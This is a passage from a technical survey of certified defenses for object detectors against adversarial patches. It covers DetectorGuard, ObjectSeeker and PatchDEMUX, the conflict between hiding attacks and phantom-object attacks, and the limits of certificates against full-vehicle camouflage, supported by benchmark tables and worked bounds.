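| COCO, YOLOv4 | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% / 73.4% | 1.6% |
| COCO, perfect | 11.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 100% / 99.0% | 1.2% |
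| KITTI, YOLOv4 | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 93.1% / 92.4% | 1.7% |
| KITTI, perfect | 32.0% | 11.1% | 2.1% | 100% / 99.0% | 1.5% |

Clean performance hardly changes, even though the AP figures count every object in an image with a false alert as missed. But the guarantee covers few objects, about 1 in 13 on VOC and 1 in 50 on COCO when the attacker can put the patch on the object itself.

Some of the false alerts are useful. On VOC, the false alert rate is 0.9% with the perfect detector and 4.0% with YOLOv4. The perfect detector draws a box around every labelled object, so most of the additional alerts probably point to real objects that YOLOv4 missed.

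Xiang and colleagues later tested DetectorGuard with a newer detector, YOLOR, and a patch covering 1% of the image. Certified recall for far-, close- and over-patches was 32.7%, 25.1% and 12.0% on VOC, and 13.7%, 8.0% and 3.0% on COCO. False alerts rose to 5.2% on VOC and 2.4% on COCO. They defined the three patch locations somewhat differently, so these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

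On one graphics card, DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as the detector alone. On VOC, YOLOv4 takes 54.0 milliseconds per image, the objectness map takes 48.5, and the matcher takes 0.2. With two cards, the detector and the classifier can run at the same time, which cuts the total to 54.2 milliseconds.

### The robust classifier as the bottleneck

Most objects have no certificate even against a tiny patch because the classifier doesn't mark them strongly enough. A better detector would not help much, since even a perfect one raises certified recall by at most 4 points. When Xiang and Mittal shrank the patch from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels, certified recall on VOC rose by only 2.0 points for close-patches and 2.8 for over-patches.

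The high threshold causes this. Objects the classifier misses are harmless on clean images, but an object missing from the map can't trigger an alert when a patch hides it from the detector. A lower threshold would certify more objects but cause more false alerts. Larger windows give the classifier more context and reduce false alerts, but the patch then affects more windows.

Small objects are especially hard to certify because the 32 × 32 patch can cover them completely. About 15% of objects in VOC and 45% in COCO and KITTI are smaller than the patch. Larger objects are easier to certify. For example, about 60% of dogs in VOC are certified against close-patches.

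Xiang and Mittal expected progress in robust classification to improve DetectorGuard, but not every robust classifier suits it. Using PatchGuard's robust masking lowered certified recall for over-patches on VOC from 8.3% to 4.7%, because its worst-case bound is looser. PatchCleanser is much more accurate, but it would need at least 36 predictions for each of the 1,681 windows, whereas DetectorGuard runs BagNet once and reuses the grid. ObjectSeeker does not use a robust classifier and certifies about two to six times as many objects, but it needs much more computation.

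### What an alert means for a moving car

Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control to the driver after an alert. A driverless car would have very little to act on, because DetectorGuard withholds all the boxes in the image, including correct boxes around pedestrians. The matcher has already located the unexplained cluster, so a car could keep the boxes and treat the cluster as an unidentified obstacle, but the published design does not include this.

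As with other alert-based defenses, an attacker can cause alerts on purpose. The scores in the grid have no upper limit, so a patch can create a strong cluster where there is no object.

False alerts are a problem even without an attacker. At ten images per second, the 1.7% rate on KITTI would mean a false alert about every six seconds on average. The car could ignore alerts that last only one image, but it would lose the guarantee for that image, since a real attack might produce the same brief alert.

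## ObjectSeeker: detecting objects on partly masked images

DetectorGuard certifies few objects because it depends on a weak robust classifier. ObjectSeeker avoids the need for such a classifier by running an ordinary detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part blanked out. It adds the objects found in these copies to the detector's normal output. If one copy hides the whole patch but still shows enough of a pedestrian, the detector can find the pedestrian in that copy without interference from the attacker.

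### Hiding one side of a line

ObjectSeeker divides the image with k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones. For each vertical line, it blanks out everything to the left and runs the detector, then blanks out everything to the right and runs it again. It does the same above and below each horizontal line. This produces 4k masked images, or 120 at the default setting of k = 30.

In a 640 × 640 pixel image, 30 vertical lines are ⌈640 / 31⌉ = 21 pixels apart, at columns 21, 42 and so on up to 630. Suppose a 64-pixel square patch, which covers 1% of the image, occupies columns 200 to 263. The lines at 210, 231 and 252 cross it. Each of the other 27 vertical lines has the whole patch on one side, so one of its two masks hides the patch completely. The smallest such mask on the left hides columns 0 to 272, and the smallest on the right hides everything from column 189 onwards.

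Unlike PatchCleanser's masks, ObjectSeeker's don't depend on the patch's size. A bigger patch crosses more lines, but any line it doesn't cross still gives a mask that covers it completely. No mask covers a single patch completely only if the patch stretches across nearly the whole image in both directions, as a long diagonal stripe would.

The certificate depends on the patch's size, because masks that cover a larger patch must hide more of the object. The certification procedure therefore needs the exact set of allowed patch regions. A defender can run the procedure for several patch sizes without changing the deployed system.

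Such large masks hide much more than the patch. Suppose a car covers columns 150 to 449 and the same patch is in the middle of it, at columns 268 to 331. The nearest lines that miss the patch are at 252 and 336. The better of the two masks leaves columns 336 to 449 visible, which is 38% of the car's width, although the patch covers only 21%. The horizontal masks have the same problem. If the patch is beside the car, a line often fits between them, so one mask can hide the patch and leave the whole car visible.

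### Removing duplicate boxes

A car that remains partly visible in 80 masked images can produce 80 extra boxes, and the usual scoring counts every duplicate as a false positive. Xiang and colleagues found that precision was very low when they left the duplicates in.

Comparing boxes by IoU would miss many of these duplicates. A box around the visible half of a car has an IoU of only 0.5 with a box around the whole car. ObjectSeeker instead uses intersection over area (IoA), the same measure as in certified recall:

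IoA(a, b) = (area shared by a and b) / (area of a)

Boxes with different labels have an IoA of zero. The half-car box lies entirely inside the whole-car box, so its IoA with that box is 1. The order matters, because the IoA of the whole-car box with the half-car box is 0.5.

Call the boxes from the unmasked image base boxes and those from the masked images masked boxes. The pruning then has three steps:

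1. Delete every masked box whose IoA with some base box exceeds a threshold τ, set to 0.6 by default.
2. Group the remaining masked boxes that lie almost entirely inside one another, and merge each group into one box that covers them all.
3. Return the base boxes together with the merged boxes.

On a clean image, the base boxes usually cover all the objects the detector can find, so the first step deletes nearly all the masked boxes and the output is close to the detector's normal output. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the detector, no base box covers the pedestrian, so the first step keeps the pedestrian's masked boxes and their merged box appears in the output.

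ObjectSeeker also requires higher confidence for masked boxes than for base boxes. With the detector YOLOR on VOC, for example, when the cutoff for base boxes is 0.5, the cutoff for masked boxes is 0.9. Lowering the masked-box cutoff would certify more objects but let in more wrong boxes.

### The survival bound

An attacker can't change a masked box if the mask hides the whole patch, but might get it deleted by making the detector report a suitable base box. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can create any base boxes, and any masked boxes in images where the patch is still visible. But a base box can delete a masked box only by covering more than 60% of it, and a base box that does this usually covers part of the object too.

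To make this exact, let g be the object's true box, m a masked box from an image in which the mask hides the patch, and b a base box that deletes m. Write |m| for the area of m, and m \ g for the part of m outside g. Because b deletes m,

|m ∩ b| > τ|m|

At most |m \ g| of this shared area can lie outside the object. The rest lies inside both g and b, so

|g ∩ b| ≥ |m ∩ b| − |m \ g| > τ|m| − |m \ g|

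Dividing by the area of the object gives the bound:

IoA(g, b) > L,  where L = (τ|m| − |m \ g|) / |g|

If no base box deletes m, then m covers a share (|m| − |m \ g|) / |g| of the object, which is more than L because τ is less than 1. Merging m with other boxes can only increase this share. Either way, the final output contains a box with the right label that covers a share of the object greater than L.

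ObjectSeeker certifies an object at threshold T if, for every allowed patch position, some mask hides the patch and leaves a masked box with L > T.

For example, let a car's true box be 100 pixels wide and 60 high, with an area of 6,000. A mask hides the patch and the left half of the car. The detector draws a 60 × 60 box around the visible half, which extends 10 pixels beyond the car's right edge. Then |m| = 3,600 and |m \ g| = 600, so

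L = (0.6 × 3,600 − 600) / 6,000 = 0.26

If this masked box survives, it covers half the car. If a base box deletes it, that base box covers more than 26% of the car. For this patch position, this masked box is enough to meet the condition at T = 0 or T = 0.2, but not at T = 0.3.

At T = 0, the condition reduces to |m \ g| < τ|m|, which is met at the default τ = 0.6 when more than 40% of the masked box lies on the object. L reaches its maximum, τ, when the masked box is perfect (m = g), so the default setting cannot certify any object for T = 0.6 or above. A higher τ would strengthen the bound but leave more duplicates in the output.

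The procedure needs only one good masked box for each patch position, whereas PatchCleanser needs all 666 of its predictions to be right. This is because a classifier has to choose one label from conflicting predictions, while a detector can return extra boxes without removing correct ones. Because ObjectSeeker tolerates extra boxes, it is also vulnerable to phantom objects.

### Certified recall by patch location

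Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with YOLOR, which finds and labels objects in one pass, and with a two-stage detector built on a Swin transformer. The attacker had one square patch covering 1% of the image. A far-patch is more than 10% of the image's dimensions away from the object, an over-patch has at least one pixel inside the object's box, and a close-patch is anything in between.

The table gives certified recall at T = 0, with the confidence cutoff set so that the defended detector finds 80% of objects in clean images (60% on COCO). The last column ignores labels for a fair comparison with DetectorGuard, which doesn't guarantee them.

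| Dataset and detector | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch | AP without / with defense | Over-patch, ignoring labels: ObjectSeeker / DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% | 94.3% / 92.9% | 21.5% / 12.0% |
| VOC, Swin | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% | 93.9% / 92.6% | 26.9% / 10.4% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% | 70.3% / 69.3% | 18.1% / 3.0% |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% | 69.6% / 68.9% | 14.2% / 2.4% |
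| KITTI, YOLOR | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% | 93.2% / 92.9% | 10.3% / 0.7% |
| KITTI, Swin | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% | 89.5% / 89.4% | 10.6% / 0.7% |

The relevant column depends on where the attacker can put a patch. The far-patch figures might apply to a poster on a wall across the street, but not to a pattern on a pedestrian's shirt. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against an attacker who can use any location is the same as for over-patches. So unless there is reason to think the attacker can't put a patch on the object, the relevant figure for YOLOR on the KITTI street scenes is 10.3%, not 82.3%.

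As with DetectorGuard, small objects are the hardest to certify. About 10% of objects in VOC and 47% in COCO are smaller than this patch, and some are so small that they fit between two neighbouring lines. Large objects are easier to certify even against far-patches, because the detector is more likely to recognize a partly masked object if it is large.

The two detectors rank differently on VOC and COCO, possibly because Xiang and colleagues tuned the cutoffs separately. On COCO, they accepted Swin's masked boxes only at confidence 0.9 or higher, compared with 0.7 for YOLOR, although confidence values from different detectors are not directly comparable.

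The defense lowers clean AP by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Some of this loss comes from wrong labels on partly hidden objects. A detector given only half of a motorbike may label it a bicycle, and ObjectSeeker keeps that masked box because its label differs from the correct base box's label. Ignoring labels recovers up to 0.5 points. ObjectSeeker never raises alerts, so its mistakes appear as extra boxes rather than false alerts.

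ObjectSeeker's worst-case advantage over DetectorGuard almost disappears against a known attack. In Zheng and colleagues' test with a single patch from a published attack, ObjectSeeker's AP for people was less than one point higher than DetectorGuard's.

### What counts as detected

At the default T = 0, the certificate guarantees only that some box with the right label will overlap the object, even if it overlaps only a pedestrian's elbow. As with DetectorGuard, a box around a neighbouring pedestrian may also be enough. For ObjectSeeker, this can happen when more than 40% of a masked box around one pedestrian lies inside the other's true box. Because the certificate is so lenient, certified recall on KITTI can be above 80% even when the detector finds only 80% of objects by the usual standard of an IoU above 0.5.

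Raising T makes the guarantee more demanding. Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall for YOLOR on VOC over the whole range of T and got about 34.5% for far-patches, 25.7% for close-patches and 4.35% for over-patches. Since no object can be certified at T = 0.6 or above, the highest possible averages, given the results at T = 0, are about 35%, 28% and 11%. Certified recall is therefore nearly constant for far-patches until T approaches 0.6, but falls quickly for over-patches. This fits the geometry of the masks, since every mask that hides a patch in the middle of an object also hides more than half the object.

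Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 may be enough for counting objects or recognizing traffic signs, while a robot steering around large obstacles needs a higher threshold. The counting example seems doubtful, because one box can satisfy the certificates of several objects. In the worst case, an attacker makes the detector report a single "car" box that covers the whole image. Every masked box around a car lies inside this box, so the pruning deletes them all and leaves only the large one. Every certificate for a car still holds, even with a high T, because the box covers 100% of each car.

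Under this standard, certified recovery differs little from certified detection. Xiang and colleagues point out that DetectorGuard could meet the same overlap requirement by replacing each alert with image-sized boxes for every class. ObjectSeeker's practical advantage is that its boxes are usually reasonable, especially on clean images, where a false alert from the modified DetectorGuard would produce useless ones.

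A second version of ObjectSeeker limits the size of the box as well, but only for far-patches. It separates masked boxes that are well clear of the mask from those that touch it or come close. Boxes in the first group should show whole objects, so they can be compared by IoU. Let A be the area of the true box that the masked box misses, B the area they share, and C the area of the masked box outside the true box. If another box removes this masked box because their IoU exceeds τ, its IoU with the true box is more than

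(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C)

With τ = 0.8 and areas of A = 600, B = 5,400 and C = 300, the bound is 4,260 / 6,300, or about 0.68. This exceeds 0.5, so the output must include a box that ordinary scoring would count as correct. At this standard, YOLOR's certified recall for far-patches was 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO, and Swin's was 34.9% and 28.6%. Xiang and colleagues leave comparable guarantees for close-patches and over-patches to future work.

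### Larger patches and other shapes

Increasing the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changed YOLOR's certified recall on VOC for far-patches and close-patches, because the patch's size matters little as long as a line fits between the patch and the object. For over-patches, certified recall fell gradually, since a larger patch leaves less of the object visible.

The shape of the patch had little effect on certified recall. Xiang and colleagues tested rectangles that covered 1% of the image, with one side up to 16 times as long as the other. Certified recall stayed between 58.8% and 58.9% for far-patches and between 46.6% and 46.7% for close-patches. For over-patches, it ranged from 16.8% to 21.3%. PatchCleanser needed six sets of masks to cover such rectangles, while ObjectSeeker used the same masks for every shape. ObjectSeeker's design also extends to two patches, but this takes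 much more computation.

### Running cost

At k = 30, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image, once on the original and 120 times on masked copies. Xiang and colleagues chose this setting because using more lines barely increased certified recall. Using fewer lines saves time but leaves wider gaps between them, so the masks hide more of the image than necessary. DetectorGuard is much faster, and it certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when the defense must run in less than about 20 times the detector's running time.

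The fastest published configuration processes a VOC image in about 40 milliseconds. It uses k = 10, which gives 40 masks instead of 120. The timings below are for YOLOR on RTX A4000 graphics cards.

| Masks | Image size | Graphics cards | Time per image | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,280 pixels | 1 | 770.6 ms | 58.8% |
| 40 | 1,280 pixels | 8 | 117.4 ms | 58.8% |
| 40 | 640 pixels | 8 | 39.6 ms | 58.4% |

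Eight graphics cards make the defense 6.6 times as fast, because they can process different masked images at the same time. Halving the image's width and height makes it another three times as fast. Halving them again, to 320 pixels, reduces certified recall to 41.2%. If running time grows in proportion to the number of detector runs, processing the default 120 masks would take about 2.3 seconds per full-size image on one card.

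The certified recall in this table matches the far-patch results, so it doesn't show how much the shortcuts lower recall when the patch is on the object. Wider gaps between lines probably matter more in that case, because they make each mask hide more of an object that the patch already partly covers.

Eight workstation cards are a lot of hardware for a car. Xiang and colleagues suggest applying the defense to only some frames of a live video, or using it on recorded video, where speed matters less. The first option leaves the other frames without a guarantee.

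### Later certified work on detectors

Xiang and colleagues presented ObjectSeeker at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. As of late 2026, no later defense appears to have raised object detectors' certified recall against patches. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of eleven defenses included only two certified ones, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. PatchDEMUX, also from 2025, certifies lists of labels without boxes. MRCert and the 2026 work on traffic signs concern classifiers.

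Researchers have made some progress on certifying detectors against other kinds of attack. Besides median smoothing, Lébé and colleagues describe two methods. One bounds the overlap of boxes for single-object detectors. The other certifies a runway detector, on crops of 128 × 128 pixels, against small changes spread over the image, but not against patches. They consider both methods too limited for large detectors and datasets.

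Attackers don't have to limit themselves to one patch. *Adversarial Background*, by Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, applies an adversarial texture to the whole scene, so hiding one side of a line always leaves some of the pattern visible on the other. In simulation, the attack lowered recall for people by 43 points with an undefended YOLOv5 detector and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker. This doesn't contradict any certificate, because the texture is far outside the threat model.

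## PatchDEMUX and the problem of phantom objects

ObjectSeeker protects real objects by adding boxes to the detector's output. Xiang and colleagues certify only that an attacker can't hide an object, and adding boxes also makes phantom objects easier to create.

### Why the two protections conflict

ObjectSeeker returns every box that the detector finds in the unmasked image, so a phantom that fools the undefended detector also appears in ObjectSeeker's output. The 120 masked views give the attacker more chances, because a patch that fails on the whole image may still add a phantom to the output by succeeding in just one view that leaves it visible. The higher confidence cutoff for masked boxes makes this harder but not impossible.

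The opposite rule would keep a box only if the detector finds it in every view. At least one view hides the whole patch, so the phantom should be missing from that view and the rule would remove it. But an attacker could then hide a real pedestrian by suppressing its box in a single view.

Suppose a defense uses four masked views of a street, and only the third view's mask covers the patch. In one attack, the patch hides a real pedestrian, so the detector finds the pedestrian only in the third view. In another, the patch makes the detector report a false pedestrian in every view except the third. The table shows the result of each possible rule.

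| Keep a box found in at least | Real pedestrian (found in 1 view) | Phantom pedestrian (found in 3 views) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 view | kept | kept |
| 2 views | lost | kept |
| 3 views | lost | kept |
| 4 views | lost | removed |

A compromise between the two extremes is worse than either, because it fails against both attacks.

Let n be the number of views, h the number that hide the patch, and m the number in which a box must appear for the defense to keep it. The attacker can remove a real object from all but h views, so the object is safe only if m ≤ h. The attacker can place a phantom in n − h views, so the defense is sure to remove it only if m > n − h. Both conditions can hold only if h is more than half of n. ObjectSeeker can never meet this requirement, because its masks come in pairs that cover opposite sides of a line, and at most one mask in each pair can hide the patch.

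The narrow bands of derandomized smoothing can satisfy this requirement because a small patch touches only a minority of them. But a narrow band rarely shows enough of an object for a detector to draw a box around it.

One patch can both hide real objects and create a false one, so a defender can't avoid the problem by guessing which attack to expect. In *DPatch* (2018), a 40 × 40 pixel patch made a detector report only the patch and ignore every real object in the image. ObjectSeeker's rule might recover the real objects but would keep the false box. Requiring all views to agree would remove that box, but the real objects would still be missing.

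### One yes-or-no question per class

PatchCleanser relies on its second round of masks instead of counting views, so on a certified image it can protect a "no" answer as well as a "yes". Jacob and colleagues' PatchDEMUX applies PatchCleanser to multi-label classifiers, which list all the classes of object in an image. It runs PatchCleanser separately for each class, on a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a dog?" or "Is there a bicycle?"

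The certification procedure checks each answer separately. A certified "yes" means that the attacker can't remove the class from the list, and a certified "no" means that the attacker can't add it. A present class with a certificate counts as a true positive. The procedure assumes the worst about classes without a certificate, so it counts present ones as false negatives and absent ones as false positives. The usual formulas then give certified recall and precision for the list.

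Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and the classifier has 80 classes. Certification succeeds for "people" and for 75 of the 77 absent classes, but fails for "dog", "bicycle", "cat" and "motorbike". At worst, a patch removes "dog" and "bicycle" from the predicted labels and adds "cat" and "motorbike". Certified recall and certified precision are both 1 / (1 + 2), or 1/3.

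### Using the patch's location

This calculation can be too pessimistic, because a single patch may not be able to cause all these errors at once. Jacob and colleagues give an example in which none of the three classes present has a certificate, so certified recall is zero. However, "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner, and "people" only to one near the top. A single patch can therefore remove at most two of the classes, so at least one stays on the list and certified recall rises to 1/3. The guarantee doesn't specify which class will remain, since that depends on where the attacker puts the patch.

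This method, called location-aware certification, uses predictions that PatchCleanser has already made to find the vulnerable places. PatchCleanser's proof guarantees that a class is safe from any patch inside a mask m* if all predictions involving m* are correct for that class, even if predictions with other masks are wrong. The method therefore lists the unsafe masks for each uncertified class. It then counts how many of the classes present in the image are unsafe at each mask and takes the highest count as the new limit on missed classes. It limits false classes in the same way. The method assumes a single patch, but the basic calculation also works for several patches if the masks can cover them all.

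### Results on COCO

Jacob and colleagues tested PatchDEMUX on about 41,000 COCO photographs with a vision transformer, 36 masks and a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Setting | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Clean images, no defense | 91.1% |
| Clean images, PatchDEMUX | 85.3% |
| Certified, basic calculation | 41.8% |
| Certified, location-aware, worst case | 44.9% |
| Certified, location-aware, attacker only tries to remove classes | 46.0% |
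| Certified, location-aware, attacker only tries to add classes | 49.5% |

Location-aware certification raises certified average precision by about 8 points if the attacker only wants to add false classes, and by about 3 points if the attacker can have any aim. The 3-point figure is conservative because it combines the worst patch location for missed classes with the worst for false ones, and a single patch may not be able to occupy both.

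These figures cannot be compared with a detector's average precision, because they all measure lists of classes rather than boxes, and the calculation leaves out recall below 25%. At a certified recall of 50%, certified precision is 56.0%, so for every 100 correct class labels in the test set, PatchDEMUX is certain to return 50, and patches could add at most about 39 false ones, compared with 48 under the basic calculation.

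On VOC, which has 20 classes to COCO's 80, location-aware certified average precision was 56.0%, even without training on masked images. On COCO, such training raised the certified figures by 6 to 7 points. The best version, Greedy Cutout, covers each training image with a pair of the defense's own masks, chosen to cause a large error. It beat training with random squares by just under a point, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from training with any large masks.

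PatchDEMUX is slow, with a median time of 5.7 seconds per image, compared with 31 milliseconds for the undefended classifier. One run of the classifier gives predictions for all 80 classes on a masked image, so the time doesn't grow 80-fold. But having more classes makes it more likely that at least one will need a long second round. Using 16 masks instead of 36 reduced the time to 1.9 seconds and lowered average precision by no more than 2 points.

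### What a list of classes leaves out

PatchDEMUX can miss small objects even without an attack. Suppose a photograph of a field contains one small dog that a single mask can hide. With that mask in place, the classifier correctly outputs "no dog", and adding a second mask doesn't change the output. PatchCleanser's rule then makes "no dog" the final answer, although the dog is clearly visible in the unmasked photograph.

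Any defense that certifies the empty field against a false "dog" must also miss a real dog small enough for a patch to cover, because the attacker's patch could be a photograph of the same dog in the same place, which would produce an identical image. Such misses probably account for some of the loss in PatchDEMUX's performance on clean COCO images, many of which contain small objects. At 75% recall, PatchDEMUX lowers precision from 96.1% to 87.8%.

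The list also doesn't give the number of objects in each class. If a street contains twenty cars, a patch could hide nineteen of them without violating a certified "yes" for "car". Phantoms of a class that is already present don't count as errors either. If a real pedestrian stands on the pavement, "pedestrian" is a correct answer even if a patch makes a detector report another one in the middle of the road. The list also lacks positions, which are needed to determine whether a car should brake.

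PatchDEMUX could still be useful as a check on a detector. If it output "no pedestrians", the system would discard every pedestrian box. If that output were certified for an empty road, no allowed patch could create a phantom pedestrian there. But the check would also discard a correct box around a lone, distant pedestrian if one mask could hide that person. The two protections would therefore conflict again, and no published work appears to have tested PatchDEMUX as a check on a detector.

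### Phantom attacks on defended detectors

In the supplement to their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues tested nine uncertified defenses against phantom objects. They made a patch that the detector YOLOv2 mistakes for a person and placed it at random in photographs with no people. The images were 416 by 416 pixels, and the patches were 30 to 80 pixels across. Average precision here measures how reliably a detector reports the patch as a person, so lower is better. The table shows four of the six detectors.

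| Defense | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 23.4% | 3.0% | 10.6% |
| PAD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NutNet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NAPGuard | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 3.1% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| DIFFender | 6.7% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 0.9% |
| Zmask | 6.5% | 9.7% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Jedi | 19.3% | 11.3% | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| SAC | 18.2% | 24.1% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
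| Adyolo | 35.1% | 25.8% | 4.7% | 13.3% |

The best defenses here, PAD, NutNet and NAPGuard, were also the best against hiding attacks. All three try to find the patch and erase it before the detector runs. Erasing the patch works whether it was meant to hide an object or create one, so these defenses avoid the conflict that ObjectSeeker faces. However, none of them is guaranteed to find the patch.

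Adyolo fails because it uses a version of YOLOv2 trained to recognize "patch" as an additional class, and this network also mistakes the phantom patch for a person. Zheng and colleagues write that only Adyolo made results worse, but in their own figures five of the nine defenses did so on SSD. The undefended figure for SSD was already very low, so the SSD results are little evidence of how well the defenses work.

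The test is also easier to withstand than a determined attack, because the patch was designed for YOLOv2, worked much less well on most of the other detectors, and was not adapted to any defense. In the benchmark's separate tests with adaptive hiding patches, Zheng and colleagues found NutNet easier to attack than DIFFender, so NutNet's zero scores may not hold up against an adaptive attack. PAD held up better but took about 30 seconds per image, compared with 71 milliseconds for NutNet.

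The phantom test did not include DetectorGuard or ObjectSeeker. With the same detector and confidence cutoff, ObjectSeeker would have reported the false person in every image where the undefended detector did.

### False boxes and decoys

No published certificate appears to limit the number of false boxes that a patch can make a detector produce. PatchDEMUX comes closest, but it limits the number of false classes, not false boxes.

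Xiang and Mittal propose that DetectorGuard recheck each box with a robust classifier, but they explain that this is only an empirical defense against phantoms. If the patch fills a small part of a false box, most of the box is genuine background, and the classifier will probably reject it. If the patch fills nearly all of the box, there may be too little background to show that the box is false. They consider this acceptable because the box correctly locates the patch, and "the class label for patches is undefined".

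That may be acceptable for scoring a detector, but a car could still brake for the box. If the patch looks like coloured noise, a person would also say that the image contains no pedestrian, so a detector that reports one has made a mistake.

This test doesn't work for a full-size picture of a tank laid out in a field, or for an inflatable model. Someone labelling an aerial photograph might write "tank" for either one, and a detector that gives the same answer would match that label. An analyst counting working tanks would want "no tank". Both answers are reasonable, and if the decoy is good enough, no one can choose between them from the photograph alone.

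A certificate protects a correct output, which for an ordinary phantom attack is the output for the same scene without the patch. An inflatable tank is a real object in the scene, so a photograph of it is already a clean image, and the certificate would protect whichever label the evaluator had chosen. The printed picture of a tank could count as a very large patch, with the empty field as the clean image. But a detector guaranteed never to report the picture would also miss a real tank that looked the same from the air.

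## Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle

Most published certificates cover a patch that occupies 1% to 3% of the image. A paint scheme can put an adversarial pattern on nearly every visible part of a vehicle, which is usually a larger area than these certificates allow and leaves the detector very little of the original vehicle to recognize.

### How much of the image the attacker controls

Suppose a van fills 10% of a 640 × 640 pixel image, and paint covers 80% of its visible surface, everything except the glass, tyres and lights. The attacker then controls 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of the image, or about 32,800 pixels, compared with about 4,100 for a patch that covers 1% of the image.

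The area alone doesn't explain the difficulty. PatchCleanser could certify nearly half of ImageNet photographs against a square patch of this size, probably because many of them show a subject much larger than the patch. On the van, the whole 8% lies on the object the detector has to find.

ObjectSeeker, which hides one side of a line at a time, would have to hide all the paint. Suppose the van's box is 150 pixels high, and the paint spans its full width and comes down to 20 pixels above the ground. Any mask that hides all the paint then leaves at most the bottom 20 rows of the box visible, or 13% of it, so the detector would have to recognize a van from the lower parts of its tyres.

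As the van gets farther away, the paint covers less of the image but still covers 80% of the van. If the van filled only 1% of the image, the paint would cover 0.8%, which is below the usual limit on patch size. A certificate would be no easier to obtain, though, because a patch covering 1% of the image could then hide nearly the whole van.

### Why no certificate can cover every pixel of an object

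No detector can have a useful certificate if the attacker controls all of an object's pixels. Let x be a photograph of a vehicle in a field, and e a photograph of the same field without the vehicle. Let r be 0 at every pixel of the vehicle and 1 elsewhere. Assume for now that the vehicle casts no shadow or reflection, so x and e are identical outside it.

The attacker can fill the vehicle's pixels with the matching part of the empty field, which gives

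x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ e = e

Because x′ and e are the same image, no detector can both report the vehicle in x′, as the certificate requires, and report nothing in e, as it should for an empty field. A detector could keep the certificate by reporting a vehicle in every empty field, but then its reports wouldn't show whether a vehicle was there.

ObjectSeeker's threat model excludes camouflage that covers a whole vehicle. Xiang and colleagues allow patches of any reasonable size that do not cover the whole object, because "no one (not even a human) can detect a completely invisible object".

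The argument is weaker when 80% of the surface is painted. The attacker can produce an image of an empty field with some glass, lights and tyres where a van would have them. A detector certified on the van would have to report a van in this image, so it must recognize the van from those parts alone. This is not a contradiction, since such scenes hardly ever occur.

### What paint cannot change

Real paint only changes how a vehicle's surface reflects light. The vehicle keeps its outline and shadow, and the shape of its panels still affects how bright they look. These limits are missing from the impossibility argument, which models paint as if it could replace pixels.

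*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a simple formula for this. For a fixed camera position and fixed lighting, the image is

Mt + b

where t is the list of colours in the texture. The matrix M determines how much each texture colour contributes to each pixel. The constant b contains everything the texture doesn't affect, such as the background and the tyres.

Suppose white paint on a van's sunlit door gives a pixel brightness of 0.9, but the same paint on the shaded panel below gives only 0.2. If the grass behind the van has a brightness of 0.5, no paint can make the shaded panel match it. And if a glossy panel reflects enough sky to add 0.3 to every pixel, even black paint can't make that panel darker than 0.3.

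Images of the painted van and the empty field therefore usually differ, and a detector could in principle distinguish them. The difference depends on the view. A flat, matt roof seen from directly above on an overcast day shows little shading and casts only a faint shadow. Paint that blends in from one side will usually look wrong from another, but a certificate for a single image can't rely on this because the attacker may have chosen the paint for that view.

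This reply removes the proof that a certificate is impossible, but it doesn't show that existing detectors are safe. An attacker only needs to find a paint scheme that keeps the detector from recognizing the vehicle, even if the result looks nothing like the empty field.

### What a certificate over paint would need

A certificate against painted camouflage would first need an exact list of the allowed paint schemes. The list might restrict the colours, the level of detail and the painted area, as *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) does to make attacks on overhead vehicle detection more practical. The paper finds a trade-off between practicality and attack strength.

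If the list is short enough, a defender can check every scheme. With four permitted colours and six panels, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, so the defender could render them all and run the detector on each. This would be a proof for one camera position and one lighting condition, provided the renderings were accurate. With 20 panels there are about a trillion combinations, so the defender would need a method that covers many schemes at once.

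The closest work is on calculating the range of images that a changing 3D scene can produce. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, use scenes built from many thousands of soft coloured blobs called Gaussians. The colour of a pixel is a weighted sum of the blobs' colours:

pixel = Σ Tᵢ aᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i, aᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, and Tᵢ is the share of its light that gets through the blobs in front of it.

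When only the colours change, the weights stay fixed and the range for each pixel is easy to calculate. Suppose one blob has a weight of 0.6 and a red value anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a fixed red value of 0.4. The pixel's red value must lie between 0.12 and 0.42. Li and colleagues tested this kind of change by varying the red in two trees by up to 0.5, and their calculated ranges contained all the colours they sampled.

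Moving the camera also changes the weights, and the ranges become much wider. In one scene, a small camera movement changed the pixel colours by an average of 0.04 in sampled images, but the calculated range averaged 0.69, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. The main experiments each took from about 2 minutes to more than 2 hours, for images of at most 200 × 200 pixels.

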